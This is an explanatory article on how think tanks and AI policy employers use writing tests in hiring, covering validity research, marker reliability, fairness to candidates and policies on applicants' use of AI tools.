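> Governments around the world are struggling to keep up as artificial intelligence changes the economy. Incident reporting is one possible way to manage the risks. Supporters believe it would improve transparency, while critics fear it could stifle innovation. This memo covers the bill's background and the arguments on both sides, and offers some recommendations.

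And a stronger one:

> You should co-sponsor the bill only if its author agrees to exempt companies that use AI but don't develop it. As drafted, a dental practice whose booking chatbot failed for an afternoon would have 72 hours to file a federal report. The exemption would protect most small businesses, and the companies that build AI models would still have to report their failures. I am less sure the agency could handle even those reports, because the summary doesn't say how many staff it would have.

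A marker would probably prefer the second paragraph because the senator would know what to do after reading its first sentence. After reading the first paragraph, which takes up about 60 of the memo's 500 words, she still doesn't know what the candidate thinks. It could also introduce a memo on almost any AI bill, so it gives the marker no evidence that the candidate read the summary. The dental practice example shows that the candidate noticed how broad the definition was and remembered the senator's concern about small businesses. The doubt about staffing is specific enough for her office to resolve with a phone call.

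A marker might still disagree with the recommendation. Companies that use AI are often the first to see it fail, so the exemption could deprive the agency of early warnings, for example from hospitals. The rest of the memo should address this objection, perhaps by proposing that exempt companies can report voluntarily. The candidate can also use the objection to answer the last part of the prompt, by saying they would drop the exemption if evidence showed that developers rarely learn of serious failures from their customers.

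If HM Treasury had set the exercise, the memo would open with background and end with the recommendation. The dental practice could stay near the top because it shows the bill's reach, which is the background this senator needs.

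## How well do these tests identify good analysts, and are they fair?

No one seems to have published a study of whether think tank applicants who do well on writing tests become better analysts. The closest evidence is Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, which describes hiring at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Applicants went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and 12 of them then did a three-month trial. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12, plus a fifth applicant who was allowed to skip the trial because their tests were so good. In most cases the hiring team couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial.

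This doesn't show that the tests failed. All 12 had already done well on them, so their scores probably differed too little to tell them apart. To find out how well the tests identify good analysts, Open Philanthropy would also have had to hire some low scorers, which employers rarely do.

Muehlhauser worries that one of the tests, a simulated grant evaluation, may have rewarded people who already knew certain ideas, though it also gave some indication of who would suit the job. The tests that Open Philanthropy adapted from GiveWell seemed fairer and more reliable, because GiveWell had refined them for years, but they were less like the job.

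### Estimates from other occupations

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between scores on a selection test and later performance on the job. At 0 the scores don't predict performance, and at 1 they predict it perfectly. Researchers usually measure performance by asking supervisors to rate their staff.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) compares 19 hiring methods using meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Work tests had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54. The correlation was 0.51 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a set standard.

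The 0.54 came from a review published in 1984. Roth, Bobko and McFarland reviewed the literature again in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (2005) and concluded that the true figure was lower. The 1984 review didn't list the studies behind its estimate. Other early researchers had counted tests of job knowledge as work tests, or had analysed only the highest and lowest thirds of the people tested, which exaggerates a correlation. In some studies, the supervisors who rated performance had seen the test scores or run the test themselves.

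After excluding such studies, Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26. They then corrected for random errors in supervisors' ratings, which make any test look less predictive than it is. The usual correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a reliability of about 0.62 turns 0.26 into 0.33.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, restate estimates they first published in 2022 and also give 0.33 for work tests. They mainly criticise how earlier researchers applied a different correction, for *range restriction*. People hired for doing well on a test have a narrower range of scores than the whole applicant pool, which lowers the correlation between score and performance, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing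 employees, whose employers had almost never used that test to hire them, so their scores were probably not much restricted. Earlier researchers had nonetheless given these studies the large adjustment suited to studies of applicants.

That mistake inflated the estimate for cognitive ability tests, among others. It can't explain why the estimate for work tests fell, because Schmidt and Hunter's source hadn't adjusted the 0.54 for range restriction. The more likely explanation is that Roth and colleagues used newer and cleaner data.

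| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80% of estimated validities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Work tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

Structured interviews now have higher average validity than work tests, but their validity varies much more from one setting to another. Sackett and colleagues suggest that cautious employers also compare the low ends of the ranges, where work tests do slightly better. Employers can also use both methods. Unstructured interviews have the lowest validity in the table, so a small think tank that hires through informal conversations could probably improve its hiring just by writing down its questions and scoring the answers.

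These figures are a rough guide to think tanks at best. The research covered work tests for jobs from receptionist to scientist, and there is no separate estimate for policy writing. Roth and colleagues saw no clear trend by job complexity, which is mildly reassuring, but only one of their correlations came from a study of real applicants. Sackett and colleagues add that work tests generally don't suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after being hired. Many research assistants learn to write memos on the job, so a memo test may favour someone who has taken a policy writing course over someone who would learn faster.

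### What a correlation of 0.33 buys

Suppose a think tank tests a large pool of applicants and hires the top tenth of scorers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the people hired will have scored 1.75 standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people vary, and about two-thirds of applicants fall within one of the average.) Multiplying by the test's validity gives their expected performance:

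0.33 × 1.75 ≈ 0.58

The average hire would therefore perform 0.58 standard deviations above the average applicant, which is better than about 72% of the pool. If the old estimate of 0.54 had been right, the gap would have been 0.95 standard deviations. Just over a quarter of the people hired would still perform worse than the average applicant.

The calculation assumes that performance rises steadily with test scores, that everyone who gets an offer accepts it, and that 0.33 is correct for this test and these applicants. It also compares the test with choosing at random, which no think tank does. Schmidt and Hunter's formula for the gain from a new method uses the difference in validity between the new method and the old one. A think tank that replaced unstructured interviews with a work test would gain (0.33 − 0.19) × 1.75, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

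The gain also depends on how selective the employer is. Schmidt and Hunter thought few organisations could reject 99% of applicants, but GovAI accepts only 0.2% for its fellowships. If it chose the top 0.2% on a single test with a validity of 0.33, their expected performance would be about one standard deviation above average. GovAI uses several stages instead, which is sensible because, with so few places, a one-mark difference on a single test could decide who gets in.

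### Getting markers to agree

*Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which different markers give the same work the same score. Suppose one marker's reliability is 0.60. If two markers score each memo independently and the employer averages their scores, the standard formula gives:

(2 × 0.60) ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

A third marker would raise reliability only to 0.82, so adding a second marker usually helps more than adding a third. The formula assumes that the markers are equally reliable and don't make the same mistakes. If the second marker sees the first one's score, much of the benefit disappears.

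Better marking also makes the test more predictive. If a test with one marker had a reliability of 0.60 and a validity of 0.33, raising its reliability to 0.75 would raise its validity to about 0.37. Better marking wouldn't solve the problem OPM raises about relying on a single piece of work, since two markers can agree perfectly about a memo the candidate wrote on a bad day.

A scoring rubric, a written list of criteria and levels, helps because markers otherwise value different things. One may reward a clear recommendation while another prefers a careful account of both sides. With a rubric, the employer decides beforehand how many points each is worth.

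Hiding names keeps markers from being swayed by a candidate's background or by knowing the person. Open Philanthropy's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* says that the organisation's recruiters graded tests blind and advanced only candidates who met a preset standard. One recruiter stopped asking for cover letters because their formatting made them hard to anonymise. The team had also found that impressive résumés were surprisingly poor predictors of test performance, so seeing one could easily have misled a marker.

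Interviewers should score candidates before they see the test results. Roth and colleagues separately analyzed six results in which the same people were involved in both the test and the later rating. The average correlation between the two was 0.69, compared with 0.26 in studies without this overlap. The six results included ratings of training as well as job performance, so the comparison isn't exact, but the size of the gap suggests that knowing one score can strongly affect the next.

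### Complaints from candidates

In an undated Glassdoor entry, a candidate at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, described an hour-long structured interview followed by a four-hour test with two essay questions that required research and in-depth analysis. The candidate finished the test and felt confident, but never heard back. They objected that nobody in the field conducts research in a few hours and that a proper writing sample would have shown more.

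R Street replied that its assessments are meant to give a glimpse of how someone would approach a project. It said it keeps the limits short out of respect for candidates' time and adjusts its marking accordingly. It also apologised and suggested that its automated rejection email might have gone to junk mail.

The candidate is right that four hours is too short for two pieces of original research. A writing sample would have been better evidence of depth, though R Street couldn't have known who had edited it. R Street could have kept the timed test and asked one question instead of two, or supplied the sources. R Street's lenient marking is reasonable, but candidates need to know about it before the test so they can decide how deep to go.

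Four hours is also a lot of unpaid work for someone with a job or children. Several AI policy employers now pay for tests, including GovAI, Rethink Priorities and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellowship application includes a "short paid work test" (Horizon, 2026). Open Philanthropy paid for the tests in its long hiring process, and Muehlhauser reports that fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. That figure excludes people who saw the process and never applied.

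Other employers limit the time, though not always for the longest task. IAPS's 2026 posting, *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, caps any extra step at one hour, as the 2025 posting did, but gives no length for the main written task and doesn't mention payment for it.

A short test can still have an unreasonable deadline. A two-hour task may be impossible for someone who works shifts if it is due the next day, but easy if they have two weeks. Rethink Priorities gives candidates one to two weeks to submit its skills assessment.

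Time limits can also disadvantage disabled candidates, such as those who type slowly or use a screen reader. GovAI and IAPS both give an email address that applicants can use to ask for help. An applicant who needs extra time should ask as soon as the employer mentions a test. Extra time is easy to justify when the employer mainly wants to assess judgement, but harder when the job requires fast drafting. OPM advises employers to say in the job advertisement that there may be a writing exercise and when it will happen, which would help people ask early.

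A marker may mistake a second-language writer's awkward phrase for a weak argument, so it's better to score language and reasoning separately. IAPS requires professional-level English, which is fair for a job that involves writing for English-speaking officials. It is more flexible about Mandarin. It tests whether applicants for its China research role can read Chinese policy documents, but expects that even strong candidates may struggle without a dictionary or machine translation.

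In Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, people who needed a US visa were roughly 40% of applicants but 30% of the 58 who did best on the tests. Language may partly explain this, but many people who need a visa are native English speakers, and applicants who needed one may have differed in experience from those who didn't.

The same round gives some reason to think that tests favour insiders. Of the 58 top performers, 90% had heard about the job through several sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks. Those networks may have contained the strongest candidates, or the tests may have rewarded familiar ideas, as Muehlhauser worried one of them did. Blind grading can't correct for a test that rewards familiar ideas.

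Sackett and colleagues report that White candidates score 0.67 standard deviations higher than Black candidates on work tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews and 0.79 on cognitive ability tests. The work test figure covers many kinds of test, so the gap on policy writing could be larger or smaller, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a single test. GovAI's abstract reasoning test also deserves scrutiny if it works like a typical cognitive ability test, because the average validity of those tests is only 0.23 in studies from this century.

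Applicants rarely get feedback. IAPS promises every applicant a response, while Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, warned applicants for a 2026 policy analyst post that it might not reply to everyone promptly. Neither promises comments on the applicant's work. An employer that has scored a few dozen tests with a rubric could send each candidate their scores with little extra work, though writing individually to thousands of applicants would be unrealistic.

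### AI writing tools

Writing samples, prompted samples and timed exercises done at home are now weaker evidence of unaided skill, because applicants can get a competent draft from a chatbot in a minute. A time limit does little to protect against this, since a chatbot is most useful when time is short.

Chatbots also weaken the case for applying the 0.33 estimate to unsupervised tests, because Roth and colleagues published in 2005, before candidates could use them. If some candidates now use a chatbot and others obey a ban, the scores partly measure who followed the rules.

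Employers disagree about what AI use to allow. On a form for people interested in future jobs, Coefficient Giving asks for "authentic, unassisted responses" written without AI tools, a ban like the one in CNAS's AI sovereignty posting. The postings from IAPS, GovAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation don't mention AI use by applicants, though their application forms may.

Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic, an AI company that also hires policy staff, barred AI from all applications, including those for legislative analysts. By July, Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) allowed applicants to use the company's chatbot, Claude, to refine their answers after writing a first draft themselves. Anthropic still banned AI in take-home assessments and live interviews unless it told candidates otherwise, according to Fortune (2025).

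Banning AI is simple, but in take-home exercises a ban depends on honesty and puts honest candidates at a disadvantage if others cheat. It may also test candidates under conditions that no longer exist at work. GovAI, for example, gives its staff a budget for AI usage. If analysts will draft with AI every day, an employer may learn more from seeing whether candidates can catch its mistakes and improve its arguments. The case for a ban is that people who can't write or reason well without AI may not notice what is wrong with a draft.

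Some employers outside think tanks let candidates use AI if they disclose it. Code.org's *AI Use Policy in Hiring*, for example, allows this in take-home assignments. Disclosure removes the incentive to hide ordinary use, but "I used AI for editing" could mean anything from correcting commas to rewriting every paragraph. Requiring candidates to submit their prompts or first draft would be more useful. The consultancy SDDirect decides task by task whether candidates may use AI and tells them in each assessment, so they at least don't have to guess.

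Only supervision gives an employer strong evidence that a candidate wrote without help. An employer could bring finalists to its office and give them a laptop without internet access, but that is expensive and awkward for an organisation like IAPS, which hires in most countries. Employers could instead watch candidates by video, but some candidates would find that intrusive, and a candidate might have a second device out of view.

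A follow-up discussion is cheaper. SDDirect may ask candidates to discuss their answers and confirm how they used AI, and the children's charity Right To Play may ask them to elaborate in an interview, according to its *Use of AI in recruitment*. An interviewer could ask why the candidate rejected an alternative, then have them rewrite the opening paragraph for a different reader during the call. Someone who had studied a chatbot's memo carefully might explain it well, but the live rewrite would be harder to prepare for.

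Detection software is a poor basis for rejecting anyone. Chevening, a British government scholarship programme, warns in *Can I use artificial intelligence/ChatGPT to help me write my application?* that it has tools to detect AI-generated content and disqualifies fraudulent applications. Before copying this, an employer should find out how often its chosen tool wrongly flags people. If all of GovAI's nearly 20,000 fellowship applicants wrote their own answers, a tool that flagged just 1% of honest applicants would wrongly flag about 200 of them, several times the size of a cohort. Even a correct result wouldn't prove misconduct under a rule like Anthropic's, because the applicant might have written the first draft and used AI only to polish it.
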